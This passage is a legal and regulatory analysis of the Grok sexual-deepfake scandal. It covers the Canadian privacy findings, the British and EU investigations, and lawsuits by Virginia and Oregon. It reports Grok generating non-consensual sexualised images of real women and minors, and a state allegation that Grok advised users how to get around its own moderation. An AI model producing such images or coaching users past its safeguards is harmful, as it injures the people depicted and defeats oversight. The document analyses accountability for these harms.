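Both companies are American, so he first had to establish that Canadian law applied to them. Both sell subscriptions in Canada, where X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users and xAI about 1.3 million. He added that the companies can handle information about Canadians who use neither service. A Canadian actress therefore has the same protection whether or not she has an X account.

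### Why Grok needed consent

Under PIPEDA, a company needs a person's knowledge and consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, which the Act defines as "information about an identifiable individual". The Commissioner found that a deepfake is personal information because it appears to be about a particular person, even if what it shows is false. A fake nude of a woman is therefore her personal information, even though the body in it isn't hers.

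By that logic, a picture that Grok generates from a famous person's name, without an uploaded photograph, should also count. A recognisable cartoon of a congresswoman probably would too, though the Commissioner did not discuss cartoons.

The law lets the form of consent vary with the circumstances. The Commissioner's guidelines generally call for express consent, meaning an explicit yes, in any of three situations:

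- the information is sensitive
- the person would not reasonably expect the company to use it in this way
- the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm

He found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. Information about someone's sex life is sensitive, and a deepfake presents the person in a sexual situation. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for friends does not expect a stranger to turn it into pornography. Possible harms include psychological damage, job loss and blackmail.

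The argument about expectations also applies to famous women, although he wrote it with ordinary people in mind. An actress who poses on a red carpet expects newspapers to print the photograph, but she has no more reason than anyone else to expect someone to make a sexual video from it.

Grok therefore needed express consent, and neither company had any process for obtaining it. The Commissioner concluded that both had broken the consent rule.

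It is less clear which pictures count as "sexualised". He wrote of people in "sexually explicit situations", yet the estimates he cited for January include pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. He took no position on the number of illegal pictures, so he did not have to decide whether those pictures counted. His reasoning clearly covers the pornographic videos on Grok.com, but it might not cover some of the bikini pictures on X.

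### Whose decision it was

The companies replied that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". X Corp. argued that when someone tags @Grok, that user initiates and determines any use of personal information. xAI argued that the person who types the request is the one who collects and uses the information. Both added that users make these pictures for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, so the companies did not need anyone's consent.

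This argument has some merit. If a man uses software on his own computer to doctor a photograph of a woman, few people would say that the software's maker used her personal information. Grok users likewise chose the woman and typed the request.

In response, the Commissioner looked at what the companies do. Under its privacy policy, xAI collects users' prompts, the images they upload and Grok's output. X Corp.'s policy covers posts and users' interactions with them. The companies developed the tool, host it and offer it to users as part of a business. PIPEDA applies to commercial activity, so it covers what the companies do even though a user's purpose may be personal.

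This answer is convincing for a service like Grok, where xAI's own system generates the picture and, with @Grok, an xAI-run account posts it. It would be much less convincing for a developer that published a model for people to download and run at home.

Jess Asato's lawyers face a similar dispute in London over whether xAI or its users decide how Grok uses her data. They can cite the Canadian finding as an example of a regulator rejecting xAI's position, though it doesn't bind an English court.

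### What a reasonable person would accept

PIPEDA sets a separate limit on the purposes for which a company may use personal information. They must be purposes that "a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". To apply this test, the Commissioner used four factors from *Turner v. Telus Communications*, a Federal Court case:

| Factor | What he found |
|---|---|
| How sensitive the information is | Sexualised deepfakes are sensitive |
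| Whether the company has a legitimate need | It does for an image generator, but not for one that allows sexual deepfakes without consent |
| Whether a less invasive method would achieve the same ends at comparable cost and with comparable benefits | Yes, the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch |
| Whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy | No, the harm significantly outweighs them |

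The companies said they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, but this did not help them much because the Commissioner was judging the tool they had released.

The Commissioner's finding on less invasive methods has the weakest support. He wrote that a safer tool would have been possible at a comparable cost, but he gave no figures. The January test by Reuters provides some evidence for his finding, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the requests that Grok usually accepted. xAI could object that stricter filters would also block some sexual pictures of invented adults, which it wants to allow, so its users would not get comparable benefits. The Commissioner did not weigh that loss, though it seems small beside the harm to real women.

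He conceded that checking consent may be "difficult or even impractical" on a general social network or a freely accessible chatbot. In an earlier pornography case, he had expected websites to make sure that everyone depicted had agreed. He held Grok to the same standard because the companies had created the difficulty themselves through the way they built and released Grok. If they can't check consent, they have to stop Grok from making the pictures. Applied strictly, this requirement would also block deepfakes of people who consent.

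### The risks the companies had assessed

A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of how a product could harm people's privacy and how the company will reduce that risk. Canadian law does not yet require private companies to do one for high-risk products, although Dufresne (2026) called for such a requirement in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*. In this case, the assessments are useful mainly as evidence of what the companies foresaw.

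X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the image model that preceded Grok Imagine, but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, about eight months after its launch and well after the scandal. In the updated document, the company claimed that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but it did not explain what the protocol involves. The Commissioner disagreed that the protocol had been effective.

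xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It explained that @Grok offered only "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, generating a picture and posting it on X. The Commissioner accepted that @Grok did not process data in a new way, but he still thought it needed its own assessment because it posts its pictures publicly.

xAI had foreseen that someone could use its system to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, it planned to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. Abusers would then have to use accounts, which xAI could ban. It rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low".

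This plan assumes that having to use an account deters abusers, but in January they tagged @Grok publicly from their own X accounts. xAI also had not considered that many people might do this at once, which would make banning them one by one far too slow.

### Eleven days in winter

On 28 December, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls "in sexualized attire" and estimated their ages at 12 to 16. X Corp. started its crisis protocol the same day, which is also when the companies say they began investigating.

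xAI introduced its main technical measures on 8 January, eleven days later. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised pictures covers 29 December to 8 January, so nearly all of them came after the companies say they had started work on the problem. The Commissioner called the response "insufficient and untimely".

xAI could have turned off image editing, or limited it to subscribers as it eventually did, without waiting for a good filter, which can take longer than eleven days to build, especially over a holiday.

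The companies' account also supports AI Forensics' suspicion that X had added filters before it announced its ban. xAI told the Commissioner that on 8 January it had blocked @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes.

It did not extend the block to Grok on X and Standalone Grok until 14 January. For six days, a user blocked on @Grok could therefore try the same request on Grok.com, where the block did not yet apply.

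Even afterwards, the block was far from complete. Fontana and colleagues confirmed more than 1,500 conversations from February and March in which @Grok sexualised a real person.

X Corp. also tightened its internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January but did not tell the Commissioner what had changed. It said it had suspended accounts for repeated or serious violations and reported some to the police.

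#### A decrease of about half

In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that these measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He objected that the company had not said how many violations there were to begin with. A reduction by half could mean a fall from 200,000 violations a day to 100,000, which would leave Grok still causing harm on an enormous scale, or from 200 to 100, which would be a much smaller problem.

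The figure may also depend on how thoroughly X searched for violations, a problem the Commissioner did not raise. Suppose Grok produced 1,000 forbidden pictures a day before the new measures and X found 40% of them, or 400. If the measures cut the total to 250 and better searches found 80% of those, X would record 200. Recorded violations would halve even though the real number fell by three-quarters. If X searched less thoroughly after January, the figure would exaggerate the improvement.

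xAI provided no figures at all to show that its measures had worked on Standalone Grok, where it had no reliable count of harmful deepfakes to begin with. This bears directly on the pages WIRED found. A company that couldn't count the harmful pictures made with its website probably didn't know how many of them were behind public links.

X Corp. gave one precise number: by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts that it identified as child sexual abuse material or NCII after reports from users in Canada. This doesn't measure how many such posts Canadians saw. X rejected Asato's complaints and never answered the student Maddie's, so a low number of removals isn't very reassuring.

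### Five recommendations and one refusal

The Commissioner made five recommendations, and the companies accepted all but the most drastic:

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on every product until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Develop a formal process for anticipating and reducing other privacy problems with image tools and new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies say they already have such processes and are refining them |
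| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on @Grok, Grok on X and Standalone Grok, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular searches for deepfakes that got past the safeguards, and not only after an incident | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better reporting and risk assessment | Three months | Accepted |

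The companies rejected both his conclusions and the suspension. They said they were taking "all reasonable steps" against such material and that their additional safeguards made suspending the tool unnecessary. These safeguards included the filters against undressing, the limits on non-paying users, and better detection of images of minors.

The Commissioner welcomed the safeguards but wanted proof that they worked. He pointed out that the companies had mostly described what they hoped for, writing that the measures "will improve" xAI's ability to detect abuse and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention over time.

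The two sides were applying different standards. A company can take every reasonable step and still run a tool that often produces sexual deepfakes. But no filter catches everything, and the Commissioner did not say what failure rate he would accept. If "sufficient to prevent" means no failures, xAI could never have switched Grok Imagine back on.

On a more practical reading, the companies could satisfy him with a large, independent version of the Reuters test, in which an auditor sends Grok thousands of abusive requests and reports how many succeed. They could have commissioned one before June, and their refusal would be easier to defend if they had given him the results.

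A suspension would have stopped users from making new pictures with Grok Imagine, but would not have removed the pages already on Grok.com. The recommendation to search regularly for deepfakes that got past the safeguards comes closer to addressing the problem WIRED found.

Dufresne could not order the companies to suspend the tool, because current law gives him no power to issue orders. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release on the findings, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), explains this limit and lists the power to impose monetary penalties among the changes he wants. xAI could therefore reject his main recommendation without risking a fine from him. *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reports his complaint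 that he can't effectively enforce the law.

### What has happened in Canada since June

The companies promised to send the Commissioner quarterly reports, with statistics, on their safeguards and their removal of forbidden material. If they received his findings on the day he published them, the three-month deadline passed in September and the six-month deadline falls on 11 December 2026. He does not appear to have said publicly whether they have kept to the schedule. His findings and the news release contain no commitment to publish the companies' reports.

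The Canadian government has also proposed stronger laws. On 10 June it introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots. Five days later it introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) reports that the bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data.

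Outlets give different figures for the penalties in Bill C-36. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) mentions $10 million and a ceiling of 3% of global revenue. *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5%. The bill probably has two levels of penalty, with the higher one for more serious violations.

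A different body would impose the penalties instead of Dufresne, according to Parliament Audit, a small civic website. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* describes plans for a powerful new regulator that would oversee both online safety and privacy. In September the bill was still before Parliament, and Parliament Audit doesn't expect it to take effect until about 2030, so it is unlikely to provide a penalty for what Grok did in January 2026.

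### Britain and the European Union

Ofcom and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose the kind of penalty that Dufresne lacks, but their cases are against X. Most of the material WIRED described was on Grok.com, which xAI runs:

| Regulator | Companies investigated | Does the case cover Grok.com? | Maximum fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | X Corp. and xAI | Yes | None | Breach found, not resolved |
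| Ofcom | X | No | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Open at its last update in October |
| European Commission | X | Only so far as Grok is part of X or closely connected to it | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Open |

The investigation most like Canada's is by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which, unlike Dufresne, can fine companies. The office opened a case against X and xAI on 3 February about whether they had used personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok.

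#### Ofcom

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

The Act mainly regulates services where users share material with each other, search engines and services that publish pornography. A private conversation with a chatbot that doesn't search the internet falls largely outside it. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Standalone Grok. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over a separate duty to use age checks to keep children away from pornography.

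The Act might cover the pages WIRED found even if it doesn't cover making the pictures on them. Ofcom said that the Act can cover a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, and a public link lets users do something very similar. The February statement concerned how Standalone Grok creates pictures and did not mention public links. Much would depend on whether someone who only opens a link counts as a user of Grok. This question doesn't arise for posts on X that contain the links, because X is a social network.

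On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had broken the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without reaching a decision, so that it could finish the rest of the case sooner.

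It is still examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal material, took proportionate measures against it and removed it quickly. These duties cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and are the most relevant to complaints like Asato's that X acted slowly.

By October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence that X had broken the law. X has the right to respond to such a notice before any final decision, so a fine before the end of 2026 looks very unlikely. Ofcom has promised an update this year. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it, but it says the law sets a high bar for blocking.

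#### The European Commission

The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The Commission is examining whether X did this before it built Grok into the platform in the EU.

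By then X had announced its January restrictions, but a Commission official quoted in a press report was not convinced by them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*).

X's own documents may be the strongest evidence against it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which mentions Grok as a risk. One rates the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". xAI also rated sexualised deepfakes low risk in the privacy assessment that Dufresne examined.

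X could argue that its reports did not need to cover Grok because Grok belongs to another company. Vergnolle answers that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. This answer is very persuasive for @Grok and the chatbot inside X. It is harder to establish for Standalone Grok, though X did send users there through the "Edit Image" button.

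Vergnolle presents the case as an easy test for the EU because hardly anyone disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. Vergnolle puts the number of such images at 23,000 or more, though that estimate includes children in swimwear. The Commission can avoid arguing over which images were illegal by focusing on the missing risk assessment, which X had to carry out in any case.

Vergnolle was still treating the case as undecided on 3 December. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including the misleading design of its blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge.

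The checkmark case took two years, and at the same speed a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. Other cases have been slower. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings against Meta.

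An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it hasn't yet vigorously enforced its existing ones. The ban does have one advantage over the Digital Services Act in a case like this, because it addresses the tools that make the pictures, while the Commission's investigation concerns the platform that spread them.

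## The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits and the company's defence

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and three of its companies on 23 November 2026, alleging that they had misled consumers about Grok's safeguards against sexual deepfakes. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suits as the first by American states over the issue. Both states had complained to xAI in a joint letter ten months earlier.

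### What 35 attorneys general asked for in January

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer and usually enforces its consumer protection law. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating and* (2026) lists signatories from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California, which had opened its own investigation, did not sign.

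They asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make sure Grok could no longer produce sexual images of people without their consent
- delete the images it had already produced
- act against the users who had made them
- let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content

The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's new measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images. They wanted xAI to make sure the measures worked and to honour removal requests, as federal law would require from May.

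The pictures WIRED found in June are of unknown age, but this matters less when judging xAI against this letter than against the January pledge. If users made the deepfakes of real women before 23 January, xAI had not deleted them, and if users made them later, Grok could still produce them. Either way, xAI had not done something the attorneys general asked for, although it had never promised them it would.

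Control over editing would have helped women whose harassers used photographs the women had posted themselves, as happened to Maddie, the student with the photograph from a bar. It would do much less for an actress, because anyone can upload a film still or a press photograph to Grok.com.

The city of Baltimore sued before any state did. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the city filed in March under its own consumer protection law, alleging that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people.

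### The two complaints

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, are both Democrats. They coordinated their suits and, according to Stanciuc, hired the same outside law firm, run by a former attorney general of New Jersey. Each state is suing SpaceX itself, X Corp. and two companies that formerly used the xAI name. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, compares the complaints, and Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, gives more detail on Oregon's:

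| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Law | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Oregon Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Alleged deception | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances about safety and did not disclose known, significant defects |
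| Other allegation | None | Offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" practice |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies | A court order against further violations, restitution for consumers and the return of gains | A permanent court order, the return of gains and legal fees |

Oregon's extra allegation could make a big difference to the outcome, because xAI will have to change Grok if the court finds that offering it with weak safeguards was unlawful in itself. If a court finds only that xAI misled people, the company could comply with an order by removing every assurance about deepfakes from its website and leaving Grok as it is.

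A court order could therefore require changes that the Privacy Commissioner of Canada could only recommend. Popular AI notes that the order's wording would determine what the companies had to change and how freely their engineers could choose a fix.

Consumer protection law is less suited to the women in the pictures, because it protects people who relied on what a company told them about its product. A famous woman who has never used X or Grok did not rely on any such statement, so she probably couldn't claim restitution in Virginia. She would still benefit if a court made xAI improve its filters.

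### The assurances the states call false

Both states cite X's claim to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and challenge what X said in January about its new restrictions. Oregon also cites xAI's policies against exploiting children.

The claim of "zero tolerance" is hard to prove false. The companies can argue that it describes how they treat forbidden material they find, and that no reader would take it as a guarantee that none exists. The states can answer that a company with zero tolerance would not release an image generator without basic protections.

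X's announcement of 14 January is easier to test because X said it had already put measures in place to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues found that the account was still sexualising real people in February and March. Those pictures may not all show revealing clothing, but if many do, the measures were at best much less effective than X had implied.

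Virginia's complaint also points out that people could still make such pictures with the standalone app and website. According to an Associated Press report carried by OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers, Oregon and Virginia* (2026), Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading". But X had never said that the restrictions covered the standalone app. On this point, Virginia would do better to argue that X misled people by leaving the app out, since few readers would have noticed that the announcement covered only some versions of Grok.

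The January statements also give the case limited support, because X announced its restrictions after the worst of the wave. The announcement can't have misled anyone who posted a photograph in December, so for that period the states need to rely on earlier assurances, such as xAI's published policies.

### The evidence in the complaints

OPB reports that both complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations. They also rely on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's (CCDH) estimate of three million sexualised images. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) says Grok made these images in eight days, but the estimate covers 11 days. The companies can object that the estimate includes images of ordinary swimwear and invented people, so it can't show how many images broke any promise.

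The states also say that almost 30% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still on X a week or more after CCDH identified or flagged them. The dates show only that the pictures were still up at least a week after users posted them, because the sample ended on 8 January and the count of surviving pictures dates from 15 January. This is a serious failure of detection, but leaving the pictures up for a week after someone had reported them would be worse.

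Oregon's complaint adds figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting suspected child exploitation. The complaint alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports, beginning in 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked necessary information. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, calls the other 90% "completely useless". That goes further than the complaint, since "initially" leaves open whether xAI later supplied the missing information.

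Reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January, an increase of 88%. Oregon treats this rise as evidence of weak safeguards on Grok. The rise could reflect more abuse or more thorough searching, and the companies told the Canadian regulator that they were carrying out extra sweeps at the time. X Corp.'s reports also cover child abuse material unrelated to Grok.

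The reports concern children, so they aren't evidence of how often Grok produced deepfakes of adult women. The states' announcements also begin with children, perhaps because almost nobody will defend sexualised images of them. But Virginia's complaint says the sexualised content that flooded X was "primarily of women", and both suits cover images of adults made without consent.

#### Virginia's tests shortly before filing

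Virginia says its investigators got "inconsistent results" shortly before it sued, according to Popular AI. The Record reports a stronger allegation that Grok can still produce non-consensual intimate imagery and "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures".

Inconsistent results suggest that the filters stop some requests, but they would offer little protection against a persistent user. If Grok refused nine out of ten abusive requests, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one picture. The real chance could be higher, because people learn from refusals which wording to avoid, or lower if xAI suspends the account after the first few attempts.

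The tests are valuable because they are recent. Most of the evidence about Grok's behaviour dates from the first half of 2026, and xAI could say it has since fixed the problems. To weigh the tests, a court would need to know how many requests the investigators made, what they asked for and which version of Grok they used.

### How much is one violation?

The caps of $2,500 and $25,000 apply to each wilful violation, so the total depends on what the court counts. Suppose that a court finds ten statements about safeguards to be false, that 100,000 residents of the state saw each one, and that users made 1,000 forbidden pictures of residents. The maximum penalties would be:

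| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Each forbidden picture | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Each time a resident saw a false statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

The companies' conduct is the same in every row, but the penalties differ enormously. SpaceX would hardly notice $25,000, while $25 billion would hurt almost any company. A court could also impose less than the maximum, and the companies would surely challenge the largest sums as excessive.

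Oregon asks the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. On a narrow reading, this request is closest to the first row, with omissions and tactics added to the ten statements. Oregon's penalties would then be modest unless the court multiplied them by the number of people affected. According to OPB, Virginia will prove the exact number of violations at trial.

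Oregon says its claim exceeds $1 million but gives no total. Forty violations at the maximum penalty would reach $1 million, so we can infer very little from this figure about what the state expects to win.

Having to give up profits could matter more to the company than the penalties. Nanguneri (2026) reports in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized* that Oregon wants the company to give up any profits it has made from the tool. That sum would be difficult to work out, because many people who paid for X during the scandal never made a sexual picture, and a court would have to decide which subscriptions resulted from the alleged deception. Virginia itself calls Grok a "lagging product", so the companies might argue that it made no profit.

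#### What SpaceX told investors

Before the lawsuits, SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action, Stanciuc reports. Companies disclose such threats because a lawsuit could affect the value of their shares, so the filing isn't an admission that Virginia was right.

Oregon also cites SpaceX's filings as evidence of how far the pictures could spread. According to the filings, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users over the year to 31 March 2026. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features as of that date.

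The company can hardly dispute its own figures, but they would be only a starting point for estimating how many consumers saw its assurances, because most users probably never read X's safety announcements or xAI's policies.

### The company's statement of 23 November

X's safety team responded on the day the states filed the suits. In a statement quoted by Silverman, the team said there was "no place on X or in Grok" for sexual content involving minors or for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blamed users who deliberately broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

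The team says the company "acted promptly" to tighten its protections after people misused Grok Imagine earlier in the year, and keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics. Software checks every request before Grok makes an image and every result afterwards. The company says it takes action against the accounts of people who try to get round these checks and notifies the police. It wants the people responsible prosecuted "to the fullest extent of the law".

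The companies gave largely the same defence to the Canadian regulator, who rejected it. The defence accurately describes part of the problem. Someone who spends an evening rewording a request until Grok produces a sexual picture of an actress bears most of the blame for that picture.

The defence is much less convincing for December and January. Users did not need to circumvent anything to ask @Grok in public to put a woman in a bikini. Grok also usually complied with Reuters' reporters even when they told it the person had not agreed.

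"Promptly" is also generous, since xAI took eleven days to introduce its main measures.

The statement doesn't give any figures for how well the two sets of checks work. It says the protections "are designed to refuse" forbidden requests, which is a claim about what the engineers intended. Virginia's inconsistent results could therefore be accurate even if the statement is true.

The statement is also narrower than X's January announcement. It refers to "explicit images" of real people, while the earlier announcement covered revealing clothing such as bikinis. The safety team may simply have used a familiar phrase in a short post, but if the company now prohibits only explicit images, many of the pictures that caused the scandal would be allowed.

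The team adds that trying to create "this material" is a serious crime. That is true of sexual images of children, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish someone for making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it private. Leaving offenders to the police would therefore miss some people who make deepfakes of famous women on Grok.com.

#### xAI's suit against a user

As well as suspending accounts, xAI sued a user in South Carolina in July, accusing them of using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of minors and adults. Sostav.ru's *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026), a Russian report based on The Economic Times, says that xAI filed the case in federal court in Texas. xAI alleges that the user broke its terms by uploading pictures and trying to obtain explicit material from them. The company wants damages and a ban on the user's access to Grok.

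xAI said in the suit that in 2026 it had blocked more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. These arrests are the best evidence that its work with law enforcement has results. They amount to about one for every 300 reports, although this is a poor measure of the reports' quality. Several reports can concern one person, some suspects live abroad and arrests take time.

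The figures also complicate Oregon's argument about the rise in January. If the 73,000 reports are xAI's alone, X Corp. must have sent at least about two-thirds of the 220,234 reports the two companies made that month. Some of X Corp.'s reports may have concerned Grok pictures that users posted on X, but Oregon would have to show how many.

Suing a user may deter others, and it supports xAI's position that users are responsible. But if the user did make the deepfakes with Grok, xAI's safeguards failed to prevent it, and the states could cite xAI's own complaint as evidence of that failure.

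Lawsuits against individuals also can't keep up with abuse on this scale. In just over six months, xAI blocked 52,000 accounts and sued one person, which Dupré calls a "first-of-its-kind step". Such lawsuits could replace a better filter only if the threat of being sued deterred a great many people.

Later in July, xAI sued Minnesota, one of the states behind the January letter, over the first state law to ban nudification technology on websites and apps. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI filed days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI was asking the courts to punish people who misused Grok while resisting a law that would hold the makers of such tools responsible, though a company can condemn these pictures and still believe that a particular law is unconstitutional.

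### Did xAI choose weak safeguards?

The states argue that Grok's safeguards were weak because the companies wanted them that way. Virginia alleges that Musk led a strategy of using sexual content to make Grok stand out and earn more money, and its complaint says that for the defendants, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." Rayfield makes the same argument in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), citing the marketing of "spicy mode".

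Some of the marketing evidence is weak. Virginia notes that xAI promoted Grok from the beginning as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, and The Record adds that the companies advertised its "rebellious streak". But Grok could not make pictures in its first nine months, and advertising cheeky answers doesn't show that anyone at xAI expected it to undress women.

Spicy mode is better evidence, because xAI chose to offer sexual images and videos, but its stated policy allowed nudity only for imaginary adults. Offering them made abuse more likely and gave xAI more reason to build good filters, but it isn't the same as choosing to allow deepfakes of real people.

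Virginia's complaint also quotes the companies' published instructions for Grok, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. A cautious developer of a tool that makes sexual images would have told it to refuse when someone's age was in doubt, even though people often call adult women girls.

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections the state considers standard in the industry, including adequate red-teaming before release (testers attacking a system to find its weaknesses), filters on requests and results, and evaluation by independent experts. It also alleges that the companies did not properly monitor the tricks people used to get round the restrictions. These allegations are more useful than the slogans because a court can demand xAI's test records and see what the company did.

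The companies' conduct during the scandal is harder to excuse than the original design. Rating the risk of sexual deepfakes as low could have been an honest mistake, but the companies chose, whatever their motive, to leave image editing open to everyone until 8 January, even after the pictures had spread widely on X.

Virginia also says that limiting the tool to paying users didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". "Simply" is unfair, because the number of pictures fell sharply after the change. But the people still making abusive pictures with @Grok were now paying X.

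The states have to show that the companies misled consumers and, to win penalties, that the violations were wilful. They don't have to prove that xAI wanted deepfakes. Oregon can also win by showing that it was unlawful to offer Grok with such weak safeguards. The evidence that the companies were careless and overstated what their filters could do is much stronger than the evidence that they planned to profit from abuse.

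The companies may also try to have the cases dismissed under Section 230, which protects online services from liability for their users' posts, or under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In October 2025, a judge in the Richmond court where Virginia filed its suit allowed the state's case against TikTok to proceed under the same consumer protection act, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia's Lawsuit Against TikTok Gets Green Light to Proceed in State Court* (2025) reports. He held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims. Virginia's case against xAI looks at least as strong, since the state objects to the companies' own statements and to pictures that their own software made. But the TikTok decision came from a trial judge early in that case, and another judge doesn't have to follow it.
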